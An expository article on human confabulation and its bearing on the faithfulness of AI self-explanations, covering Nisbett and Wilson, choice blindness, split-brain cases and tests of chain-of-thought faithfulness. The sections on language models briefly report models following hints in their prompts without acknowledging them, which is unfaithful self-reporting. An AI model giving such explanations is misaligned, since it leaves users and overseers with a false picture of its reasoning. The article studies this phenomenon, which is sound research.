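# Human Confabulation and the Demand for Faithful AI Explanations

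## What makes an explanation faithful, and what is confabulation?

People and AI systems that write in ordinary language both give reasons for their decisions, but those reasons may differ from what produced the decisions. An explanation is *faithful* when it correctly describes which factors produced a decision and how. Psychologists and philosophers have long studied how faithful people's accounts of themselves are, and computer scientists now study the same question in AI models.

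*Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) gives the example of a company director who has just hired a man called Tim over a woman called Arya. The director says that Tim presented himself more confidently and had more relevant experience, but Arya performed as well as Tim and her CV showed as much experience. The director chose Tim because of an implicit bias, a prejudice she does not know she has.

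The director's explanation misdescribes how she decided, because it leaves out the bias. It would probably convince a colleague who had not seen the two CVs, but it does not justify her choice. Confidence and experience are good reasons to hire someone, but these two candidates did not differ in them. If Tim really had worked two years longer in the trade, the same explanation would have justified hiring him, but it would still have misdescribed how she came to do it.

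Philosophers similarly distinguish reasons that favour an action from reasons for which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in favour of introducing it, but a corrupt chancellor might introduce it to benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Some reasons explain an action without favouring it or motivating the person. The director's bias is one of these, because she never weighed it as a consideration, yet nobody can explain her choice without it.

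### Faithful, plausible and human-like explanations

AI researchers call an explanation *plausible* when people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that their field kept confusing the two. Their example was a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on a false picture of how the model works, and Jacovi and Goldberg thought this might be the worst case.

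Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness. Raters who need an explanation don't already understand how the model reached its output, so they can only judge whether the explanation sounds right. Checking whether people make better decisions with the explanation doesn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text as its supposed reasons. It highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking explanations and perform better, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its output.

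A *human-like* explanation is similar in content, form and length to one a person would give for the same decision. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) more or less equate human-like answers with plausible ones in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*. The two usually go together, but a table of figures may convince an accountant without resembling anything a person would say, and many people explain their own decisions unconvincingly. A *post hoc* explanation is one composed after the decision. It need not be an excuse, though the phrase often suggests one. A director who correctly reported her reasons a week later would also be explaining post hoc.

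### Confabulation

Bortolotti's director is confabulating. *Confabulation* is sincerely giving reasons for what one did without having access to the real cause or realizing that one lacks it. The idea comes from the study of memory disorders, such as the syndrome that Sergei Korsakoff described in 1889, in which patients fill gaps in their memory with false recollections that they believe. According to *Confabulations and related disorders* (Dalla Barba and Kopelman, 2016), Carl Wernicke may have introduced the word to medicine in 1900, or Karl Bonhoeffer in 1904. Kopelman would still reserve it for memory disorders, but others, including the psychologist Max Coltheart, think that healthy people confabulate too. The broader use is the relevant one for explanations of choices.

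Confabulation differs from lying in that the speaker believes what she says. If the director knew that prejudice had moved her and cited experience to cover it up, she would be lying. StatPearls, a clinical reference work, gives "honest lying" as a descriptive term for confabulation in patients. Bortolotti considers a harder case, in which a director learns about implicit bias at a training workshop but cannot accept that it applies to her because she thinks of herself as an egalitarian. She has a motive for not seeing the truth, but Bortolotti still counts her as confabulating because she believes what she says.

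A confabulated reason can also be right by luck. Suppose that experience did settle the matter, through a process the director cannot observe, and that she cites experience only because directors usually do. Her statement is true, but nothing about the actual process led her to make it. Bortolotti therefore defines confabulation by ignorance of key causes and by poor grounds, and does not require falsehood. Philosophers of memory have argued similarly. Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, points out that the same confabulatory process can yield a true or a false account, and Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, argues that the fault is a missing causal link between the past and what the person now seems to remember.

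A confabulation that happens to be correct therefore counts as a faithful explanation. This means a single accurate answer cannot show whether the speaker has *privileged access*, meaning knowledge of one's own decision process that an outside observer of the same behaviour could not infer. Only a series of cases in which the usual reason differs from the real cause can show this.

The wording of an explanation also reveals little about whether it is faithful. Bortolotti adapts a well-known experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, imagining three people who each take the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and say that it was the brightest. Sylvia chose the pair because she believed it was the brightest, so her explanation is accurate although her belief about the stockings is false. Roberto chose it because of its position, and he confabulates. Swati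 was also moved by position, but she hears "why?" as a request for a justification and offers a good reason for buying stockings, without meaning to describe what moved her.

### Language models and their self-explanations

A *language model* is a program that writes by predicting, one small piece of text at a time, what should come next. Its predictions depend on a very large set of numbers, its *parameters*. Developers use a training procedure to adjust the parameters until the program predicts human writing well, and they usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Nobody writes down the rules by which the finished model decides, and working them out from the parameters is hard. A model that could report its own reasons would save much of that work.

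Each piece of text a model writes becomes part of the input for the next piece, so the model can use what it has already written. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. The model first writes that it needs the third side, then that 25 + 144 = 169, then that the third side is 13 centimetres, and finally that the perimeter is 30 centimetres. Working in steps like this often improves the answer.

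A *self-explanation* is a model's own account, in words, of why it gave an output. Readers often treat a chain of thought as a self-explanation, and a model can also write one afterwards, when a user asks for its reasons. Whether a model can confabulate in the full sense depends on whether it can be sincere, or unaware of anything. Experiments on its outputs do not settle that, so "unfaithful self-explanation" is the safer term.

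### Depending on the reasoning, or describing the process

A chain of thought can be called faithful in two senses. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) uses *causal* faithfulness to mean that the answer causally depends on the written reasoning, and *explanatory* faithfulness to mean that the text correctly describes how the model decided. An experimenter can test for dependence by changing the reasoning. If someone changes the third side of the triangle from 13 to 16 in the written reasoning and the model still answers 30, the answer did not depend on that step.

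A post hoc explanation cannot have caused the answer that came before it, so it can be faithful only in the explanatory sense. It may still be accurate. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* to defend testing such explanations.

Even when a decision depends on an explanation, the explanation may not correctly describe how the decision was made. Suppose the director takes notes before deciding, and her bias leads her to write down every weakness in Arya's interview and none in Tim's. If she then follows her notes, her decision depends on them, because she would have decided differently with different notes. But the bias that shaped the notes doesn't appear in them. A chain of thought could mislead in the same way.

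Barez and colleagues ask for both properties and add others. They say each step of a chain of thought must bear on the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the text must disclose all the critical causes, and the reasoning must be sound. Soundness fits awkwardly in this list, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would have to include its flaws. They partly concede this when they say that soundness is not a strict requirement.

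### What a faithful explanation may leave out

A faithful explanation may simplify, provided that it names the causes that mattered. People cannot list what each of their neurons did while they made a decision, and a paragraph cannot describe the work of billions of parameters. Jacovi and Goldberg observed that every explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a determined critic can always find some input on which the explanation and the process differ. They wanted researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs, instead of judging it simply faithful or unfaithful. Barez and colleagues likewise do not expect a chain of thought to put every internal computation into words.

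Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that some chains of thought that researchers have labelled unfaithful are merely incomplete. They suggest that, for practical purposes, an explanation is detailed enough if an outside observer could use it to reproduce the model's prediction. An explanation can meet that standard while omitting a cue that influenced the model. This is a fair defence of omitting small influences, but it is much weaker when the missing factor decided the answer. The director can leave out the temperature of the interview room if it made no difference, but not the bias that kept Arya from getting the job.

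### Three ways to test an explanation

Researchers check explanations against behaviour, and three procedures work on both people and models.

In a *counterfactual test*, the researcher changes one factor, sees whether the decision changes, and checks whether the explanation mentions that factor. Suppose a bank's language model rejects a loan application, then approves it after the researcher adds a sentence saying that the applicant plays the accordion. An explanation that cites a steady income and never mentions the accordion is unfaithful. When the researcher instead adds a suggested answer to the model's prompt (the text it receives), the test is called a *hint test*. Models have often followed such hints without acknowledging them. Human loan officers are harder to test because they would remember the first version of the application. Experimenters can instead show each version to a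 different group of officers, which shows whether the accordion made a difference but not which officers it swayed.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets the rule that an explanation should mention the added factor if and only if that factor changed the decision. The "only if" is there to prevent cheating, since Siegel and colleagues noticed that an explanation that repeats the entire input always mentions the decisive word. Suppose that the accordion sentence, added to 100 applications, changes 20 decisions. A wordy model mentions the accordion in 18 of those 20 explanations and in 72 of the other 80. Both rates are 90%, so a mention doesn't help a reader tell whether the accordion changed the decision. A terser model mentions it in 12 of the 20 and in 4 of the 80. It misses more of the decisions that the accordion changed, but a reader learns far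 more from its explanations. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between influence and mention is 0 for the wordy model and about 0.6 for the terser one.

Factors also differ in how much they influence a decision. A sentence that raises the chance of approval from 49% to 51% flips the decision, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% has a much larger effect but does not flip it. Siegel and colleagues therefore measure the total shift in the model's probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute changes across all possible answers. The shift is 0.02 in the first case and 0.48 in the second. A good score still covers only the factors that the researcher thought to vary, and counting mentions does not show that the explanation described each factor's role correctly.

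Another procedure swaps the option a person chose for one they rejected. An editor prefers a blue book cover to a green one. Her assistant quietly puts the green cover in front of her and asks why she chose it. If she praises the way the green stands out on a shelf, that reason cannot have produced her choice, because she chose blue. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*: failing to notice that one's choice has been swapped, and often giving reasons for the rejected option. But "The lettering is clear" might fit both covers, and praise for a calm, sea-like colour would fit the blue one. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) sorts replies by whether they trace to the swapped option, the original one, or neither. A reply that fits only the green cover proves that the editor can produce reasons without access to a cause, but not that she would have answered wrongly if nobody had switched the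 covers.

With a language model, the researcher tells the model that it chose the other option. Wu warns that a model rejecting this claim may only be matching text, since its first answer and reasoning are still in the conversation. A better test removes the reasoning. It also keeps the question neutral, because a model may accept the false claim under pressure even when it can recall its choice.

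The remaining procedure concerns *attribute weights*, numbers stating how much each feature of the options counts in a choice. Imagine a tenant who says that size matters twice as much to her as travel time when she picks a flat. A researcher shows her a hundred pairs of flats and records which one she prefers in each pair. The researcher then puts the features on a common scale, gives every flat a score equal to

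(weight of size × size) + (weight of rent × rent) + (weight of travel time × travel time),

and finds the weights that best predict her choices. If travel time turns out to weigh three times as much as size, she named real factors and got their importance wrong, an error that a simple check for mentions would miss. A language model can go through the same exercise.

In real listings large flats cost more, so to separate the effects of size and rent, the researcher has to invent flats in which the two vary independently. The formula also assumes that the tenant trades features off against each other. If she rejects everything above a certain rent and then takes the largest flat left, no single set of weights describes her choices, and a mismatch with her report may be due to the formula. A match isn't enough to show privileged access either, because a stranger could guess that tenants care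 about rent. The researcher should also ask outsiders to estimate the tenant's weights, and credit her with privileged access only if her own estimates are more accurate than theirs.

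## What shows that people misreport their own reasons?

The usual starting point is a survey that Nisbett and Wilson described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Later accounts put the shares at 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% from left to right.

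When the interviewers asked people why they had chosen their pair of stockings, nobody mentioned its position. They cited qualities such as the knit or sheerness. The interviewers then asked directly whether position could have made a difference. Almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misheard the question or the interviewer was mad. Nisbett and Wilson found this by accident while trying, unsuccessfully, to manipulate the smell of the garments. In a separate survey, 378 people compared four different nightgowns and also tended to favor those on the right.

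In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some chosen to bring a particular answer to mind later. Students who had learned "ocean" with "moon", for example, were more likely to say "Tide" when they had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

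Some of those answers were probably right, because about half of the cued students who gave the expected word would have given it anyway, though nobody can tell which half. Asking directly about the word pairs did not help much. About a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them. But for some words nobody reported an influence, and for at least one word the number who did was more than twice the number the cue had actually swayed.

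People also said they were influenced by things that made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving students found the passage, yet 86% of those who read the description said it added to the impact. Other students watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor. Their ratings were no lower than anyone else's, but 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one rating. When the problem was a badly focused projector, only 27% made the same mistake. Nisbett and Wilson called this the only case of reasonably good accuracy that they found.

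### Answering from general beliefs

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer "why?" by considering what usually causes that kind of behaviour and choosing a cause that seems to fit, without consulting any memory of how they decided. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may be applying a general belief about why people enjoy parties, rather than reporting an observation of how those people affected her mood. She may have made only a quick check that no one she strongly disliked was there.

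Some of these beliefs come from explicit rules, as when a driver says she stopped because the light changed. Others come from culture or from watching oneself, as when a golfer believes a bad round always makes him grumpy. If nothing else is available, people look for a cause that resembles the effect. Nisbett and Wilson did not think most such beliefs were false. A person who applies one will be right whenever the usual cause is also the actual one. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people know many private facts about themselves, including what they are feeling, what they plan to do and what they were paying attention to. They doubted only that people can observe how these things combine to produce a decision.

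If this is right, a stranger with a short description of the situation should explain a person's choice about as well as the person can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a long application file from a woman who wanted to work as a counsellor in a crisis centre. They varied five facts: whether she was described as attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee at her interview, had been in a serious car accident, and was someone the reader expected to meet. Readers rated her on four qualities and then said how each fact had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file answered general questions, such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her.

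Correlations for each rating (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation):

| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers guessed it equally well, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three ratings, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a very accurate report is no evidence of introspection unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

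Each of these correlations has only five data points, one for each fact in the file, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The data points are also averages, which hide differences between people. Suppose one reader cared a great deal about academic records when judging intelligence, another hardly cared, and both knew this about themselves. The average report would still have matched the observers' average guess. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can be wrong about their reasons than that they never have privileged access to them.

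### Objections and replies

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, questioned whether position had caused the choices of stockings. Shoppers may have looked at the pairs from left to right and switched to each new pair that was at least as good as the one before. Because the stockings were identical, this rule would lead them to the last pair, on the right. A shopper who followed it could truthfully deny being drawn to the right, because position only determined the order in which she looked. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that people might be "shopping around" in this way.

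This could explain why shoppers chose as they did, but not the reasons they gave. A shopper who followed the rule could have said that the pairs all seemed equally good and that she took the last one. A philosopher who commented on Newell and Shanks's article raised this problem and suggested that the study had practically invited people to confabulate. The pairs did not differ in quality, so any difference that people cited was bound to be the wrong reason. On this view, the stockings study is a poor test of introspection, because people may report their reasons well when they have some.

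The objection works well against the stockings study but less well against the others. People do have reasons for thinking of one detergent before another, and readers of the application file had many real reasons to like or dislike the applicant, but people in both studies still misjudged what had influenced them.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that participants could hardly have known the right answer. The experimenters could see that a factor mattered because they compared groups that had seen different versions of the materials, but each participant saw only one version. This is a good reason for not knowing, yet most participants did not say that they didn't know. People outside the laboratory are in the same position, since they can't see how they would have decided if one detail had been different.

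*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stockings study, argues that sceptics have confused a decision process with the causes of that process. On this view, a shopper might accurately report that she compared the pairs and judged the last one to be the softest, even if she didn't know that its position had led her to think so. This may show that introspection is trustworthy, but her explanation is still not faithful because it leaves out what settled the choice.

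Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that participants who said a noise or a passage had affected them may have been trying to give the answer the experimenter seemed to want. The broader argument is unresolved. Newell and Shanks think psychologists have exaggerated unconscious influences on decisions, partly because they test awareness badly. Sher and Winkielman (2014) replied that this understates the evidence, and Shanks and Newell defended their position against such criticism in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*.

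There seems to be no published replication of the stockings study. Later research on position effects is mixed. According to *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, some studies find that people favour items at the ends of a row, and others that people avoid them. The 52 shoppers' preference for stockings on the right may therefore have been partly due to chance, or specific to that setting. Even so, the shoppers cited nonexistent differences between the stockings.

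### Split-brain patients

In all these studies, the experimenters knew what had influenced a group but not what had influenced any one person. Experiments on split-brain patients don't have this problem. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. If such a patient looks straight ahead, a picture flashed on the left reaches only the right hemisphere, and a picture flashed on the right reaches only the left one. The left hemisphere controls speech in most people, so the patient cannot talk about what only the right hemisphere has received.

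Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described the best-known case in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They showed a patient called P.S. a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to pick matching pictures from a set. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, and with his left hand to a shovel, which went with the snow. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He seemed to find the question easy, though he could have said he didn't know why he had picked the shovel.

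Gazzaniga reported similar answers when he gave commands to the right hemisphere. One patient stood up after the word "walk" appeared on the left. When Gazzaniga asked where he was going, the patient said he wanted to get a Coke. Gazzaniga attributed such answers to a process in the left hemisphere that he called the *interpreter*, which he thought healthy people have too.

P.S. is a clear example of confabulation because the experimenters had chosen the cause and knew it could not have reached the part of his brain that was speaking. But researchers have closely studied only a few of these patients, and all of them had serious epilepsy before the operation. More importantly, they lacked the relevant information because a surgeon had cut its normal route. In a healthy brain, the snow scene would have reached both hemispheres, and P.S. would presumably have said the shovel was for the snow.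 The cases show that a person can give a fluent, confident reason without any access to the real one, but not how often this happens in healthy people.

### Choice blindness

Nisbett and Wilson's article was famous by the 2000s, but Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that no research programme was building on its experiments. To fill this gap, they had developed choice blindness experiments, which let them show that an individual healthy person had given a reason that could not have been her real one.

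In the first of these experiments, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked participants why they had chosen it. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and others had as long as they liked.

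Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Including those they reported in interviews afterwards, they detected no more than 26%. More time helped a little, but even people who had unlimited time and saw dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27% of the swaps as they happened. Across the whole experiment, swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to notice than swaps between similar ones.

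Some of the explanations could only have been about the face the participant had not chosen. In one example from Johansson and colleagues, a participant who had chosen a blonde woman said she liked the woman's dark hair. Other explanations could only have been about the original choice. One participant, looking at a picture of a solemn woman, said she had made her choice because the woman smiled. Many remarks were too general to assign to either face. The remark about the smile shows that information about the original decision can still shape what people say, even when they have not openly objected to the swap.

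Independent raters compared explanations given after a swap with explanations of ordinary choices, without knowing which were which, and found them equally emotional, detailed and confident. Participants questioned their own motives slightly more often after a swap, but still in only 5% of cases. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical interpretation, that people confabulate as a rule and that truthful reporting is what needs proof. The result doesn't establish this, because people could remember their real reasons after an ordinary choice and sound just as sure of invented ones after a swap.

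Few people care which of two strangers' faces they choose, so the same group tried the method on opinions. In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a paper survey about moral questions, then used a trick with the paper to reverse the wording of two statements, so that people appeared to have endorsed the opposite of what they believed. When they discussed their answers, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the view they had just rejected. Before the Swedish election of 2010, the researchers secretly altered voters' answers about issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. The voters noticed no more than 22% of the changes, and 92% accepted a total score that put them in the opposite camp. Hall's group and others have also found choice blindness with sounds, textures, tastes and smells, and Wu has found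 it in people who rate AI answers.

### Did people notice the swaps and say nothing?

Someone who notices a swap might keep quiet out of politeness or confusion. When the 2005 study came out, Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews had shown the effect was real and that people had not simply been afraid to speak up. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (*Restoring sight in choice blindness*, 2025) came to a different view after measuring people's pupils, which widen when something surprises them.

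In their first experiment, 41 participants compared pairs of colour photographs on a screen and chose the one in each pair they thought had scored higher in a competition. On 8 of the 30 trials, the computer then showed the rejected picture for five seconds in place of the chosen one, and the participant had to explain the choice. Participants objected to 56% of these swaps at the time. After the experimenters revealed the trick, participants looked at a sheet of all the pairs and identified 84% of the swapped ones, with few false alarms. Only 10 people objected to the first swap when it happened, but 31 identified it afterwards.

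Ten participants never objected to any swap. Nine of them later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. If they knew it was the wrong picture, they were playing along rather than confabulating.

The pupil measurements support this account. Pupils widened more after swaps than on ordinary trials, including after swaps that participants didn't mention at the time. Grassi and colleagues call their evidence of covert detection conclusive, and they write in their summary that the widening occurred whether or not people reported the swap. This slightly overstates the findings. For swaps that people neither mentioned at the time nor identified later, the widening was not statistically significant, and the researchers had usable recordings of only 16 such trials, some of which may be cases of real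 choice blindness.

A participant who identifies a swap afterwards may also not have noticed it at the time. She may remember that she preferred the lake and that she explained the forest, but connect the two only after she learns about the trick. In some ways, the swaps were also easier to notice than in the original experiment. There were more of them, participants had five seconds to look at each wrong picture before they had to speak, and nobody performed a convincing card trick in front of them. The experiment is good evidence that earlier studies counted some people as confabulating who knew what they had chosen, but it doesn't establish how many people in the 2005 study knew.

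Both lines of work suggest that people keep more information about their decisions than they report. In Grassi and colleagues' experiment, participants were more likely to object to a swap when they had been confident in their choice. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment with an interviewer who helped some participants recall, step by step, how they had chosen. Those participants detected the swap 80% of the time. So a person who misreports a reason may still have had some access to the real one.

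### Moral dumbfounding

Some of the evidence comes from research on moral judgement. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say this was wrong but struggle to explain why. Some mention the risk of a deformed child or damage to the relationship, although the story was written to exclude both. Haidt called this difficulty *moral dumbfounding*. He thinks a feeling of disgust produces the judgement and people look for arguments afterwards.

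Dumbfounding is not itself confabulation. Someone who admits she can't say why she thinks an act is wrong has correctly reported the limits of her knowledge. If there is any confabulation, it is in the reasons she offered first and then had to give up.

Even those reasons may have been her real ones. In 2015 Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman found that many people did not believe the story's premise that the siblings' actions were harmless. These people might well be guided by the thought that incest does damage. Others may hold that incest breaks a moral rule and is wrong regardless of its consequences. Bortolotti points out that it would then be appropriate for them to offer no further explanation.

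In 2020, Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied to Royzman's group that agreeing with a reason a researcher suggests does not show that the reason produced the judgement. They checked whether people also brought up harm in their own words and applied the same standard to other cases. Few did so consistently, and some still admitted that they had no reason. This re-establishes dumbfounding as a real phenomenon but does not show that disgust is the hidden cause.

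Bortolotti looks for that evidence in experiments by Simone Schnall and colleagues, in which a bad smell or a dirty desk made people's moral judgements harsher without their realising it. This would be a better demonstration, because a smell has nothing to do with the act being judged, but the effect is doubtful. In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the results of many such experiments and found only a small average effect, which disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Dumbfounding is therefore weaker evidence of misreported reasons than the experiments on word pairs or swapped faces. The philosopher who criticised the stockings study similarly objects that dumbfounding research uses hard or marginal cases, which are a poor guide to ordinary moral decisions.

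### Redefined hiring criteria

People can also misreport their reasons while citing true facts. In *Constructed Criteria*, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) asked participants to evaluate a male or female applicant for police chief. Some applicants had a good formal education but little street experience, and others had street experience but little formal education. Participants treated education as more important to the job when the man had it, though they did not think he was better educated than a woman with the same record. For a professorship in women's studies, the bias favoured the woman.

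Uhlmann and Cohen then had some participants commit to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's sex, and the discrimination disappeared. This suggests that the shifting criteria helped produce the biased decisions and were not just an excuse made up later.

Bortolotti's company director got the facts wrong, since Tim did not have more experience than Arya. An evaluator in Uhlmann and Cohen's study could say "I chose him because he is well educated" without getting any fact wrong, and she may even have given his education a lot of weight. But she leaves out that she would have given it less weight if the applicant had been a woman. A colleague could not discover this by checking her explanation against the CV, and would have to look at how she treated other applicants.

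Like many of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, this one compares groups, so it cannot identify which evaluators were biased. It also mainly measured how important people said each criterion was, not how they explained their decisions in their own words. It is strong evidence that a preference can change people's standards, but weaker evidence about what they would say if asked why.

### How often does this happen?

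The experiments show that it is easy to make people confabulate, but not how often people do it in ordinary life, because the experimenters set out to produce mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson said that they had largely picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them. They added that they were not very good at picking them, since most of the factors they expected to influence people had no effect, and many they had expected to be irrelevant turned out to matter. Their selection was therefore less one-sided than they had planned, but it was still not a sample of ordinary decisions.

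Choice blindness experiments are even further from ordinary life. The experimenter secretly swaps the picture a person chose for another and then asks why they chose it, so any reason that fits only the new picture has to be wrong. The 13% detection rate measures how often people notice a trick that hardly anyone encounters outside a laboratory. In daily life, people usually complain if they ask for tea and get coffee.

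Suppose a woman has no access to how she makes decisions and always gives the most common reason for the kind of choice she has made. In an experiment designed so that this reason plays no part in her choice, she will be wrong every time. If the most common reason is the real one for 90% of her everyday decisions, she will be wrong only 10% of the time in daily life. She answers the same way in both settings, so her laboratory error rate is very weak evidence of how often she is wrong elsewhere.

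To find how often people misreport their reasons in everyday life, researchers would need a fair sample of ordinary decisions and an independent way of knowing what caused each one. The philosopher who commented on Newell and Shanks doubted that anyone could arrange this even for a single decision, since it is much easier to set up a situation in which a person has to be wrong. Morris and colleagues have since come closer by asking people to make many choices and inferring from them what mattered to each person.

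## When do people report their reasons accurately?

The strongest evidence that people often know their reasons comes from choices that experimenters had not manipulated. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied three samples of about 240 Americans each. Every participant made 100 choices between two options, with a table showing how each option scored on nine attributes. In two samples, the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the third, they were real films, with attributes such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and participants later had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen.

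The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to report it. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of three common shortcuts and said how well each matched what they had done.

### Fitting a model to each person's choices

Morris and colleagues compared these reports with the weights and the method that best predicted each person's choices. The standard method is to take the option with the higher weighted sum, as in the example of the tenant choosing a flat. But people often simplify by considering only one attribute, by counting several attributes equally, or by noting only which home is larger and not by how much. These shortcuts can be combined, which gives six possible methods, including the weighted sum.

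Suppose a woman gives size a weight of 0.6 and kitchen quality a weight of 0.3, and ignores everything else. On scales from 0 to 1, home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.3 and 0.8. The weighted sum favours B:

A: (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.36

B: (0.6 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.42

If she notes only which home is better on each attribute, A gets the full 0.6 for size and B gets the full 0.3 for its kitchen, so she chooses A.

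Older studies of attribute weights may have understated people's accuracy in the same way. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers assumed that everyone used the weighted sum. On that assumption, the woman would take A only if size mattered more than three times as much to her as the kitchen. If she truthfully reported that it mattered twice as much, the researchers would count her as wrong. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants used the weighted sum. The criticism doesn't apply to experiments such as the one with word pairs and detergents, where researchers could see that people had missed an influence without fitting a formula.

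People don't always take the option they value more, so the models predict probabilities. If V stands for an option's total value, the chance of choosing A is

1 / (1 + e^(−k(V_A − V_B))),

where a larger k means that the person follows her own values more consistently. The researchers worked out how probable each of the six methods was, given a person's 100 choices, with a penalty for methods flexible enough to fit almost anything. They also tried the procedure on simulated choosers whose weights and methods they had set themselves. It identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them and recovered their weights almost perfectly. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, have since given language models a version of the same task.

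### How accurate were people?

The correlations below compare each person's reported weights with the fitted ones, and then average across people.

| Choices | Average correlation | Average without people who used one attribute | Named the exact method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 47% |

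People knew their weights much better than their methods. They named the right method two or three times as often as they would have by guessing at random (one time in six), but in every sample most of them got it wrong.

About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute and could score a perfect correlation just by naming it, but leaving them out made little difference. People might also have known only which attributes they had ignored, so Morris and colleagues looked separately at the three attributes that mattered most to each person. The average correlations for homes were still 0.71 and 0.80, but the one for films fell to 0.42.

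These results surprised specialists, who had underestimated how well people know what matters to them. Morris and colleagues described the task with homes to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted a correlation of 0.80, and none predicted a higher one. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average prediction of 0.32. The scientists as a group were more accurate about how well people know their procedure for choosing. They predicted that 36% of people would name the exact method, which was very close to the actual figure.

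### Could an outsider have done as well?

Participants could have reported accurately without privileged access, by relying on what most people care about or by looking back over their own choices. To test how accurate a stranger could be by these means, Morris and colleagues matched each observer with one of the participants. The observer saw all 100 pairs and the participant's choice in each, then answered the same questions about that participant's weights and method. Unlike the participants, observers were paid more the closer their answers came to the fitted ones.

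The observers still did worse, with an average correlation of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people they had watched. Those people were also more likely than their observers to name the exact method, but this difference was smaller and the statistical evidence for it was much weaker.

The experiment by Nisbett and Bellows used group averages, but here each report had to match one person's choices, so people with unusual priorities could show that they knew them. The comparison with strangers also gives a rough idea of how accurate good guessing can be. When the choices were between homes, an attentive stranger could guess a person's priorities with most of the accuracy of that person's own report.

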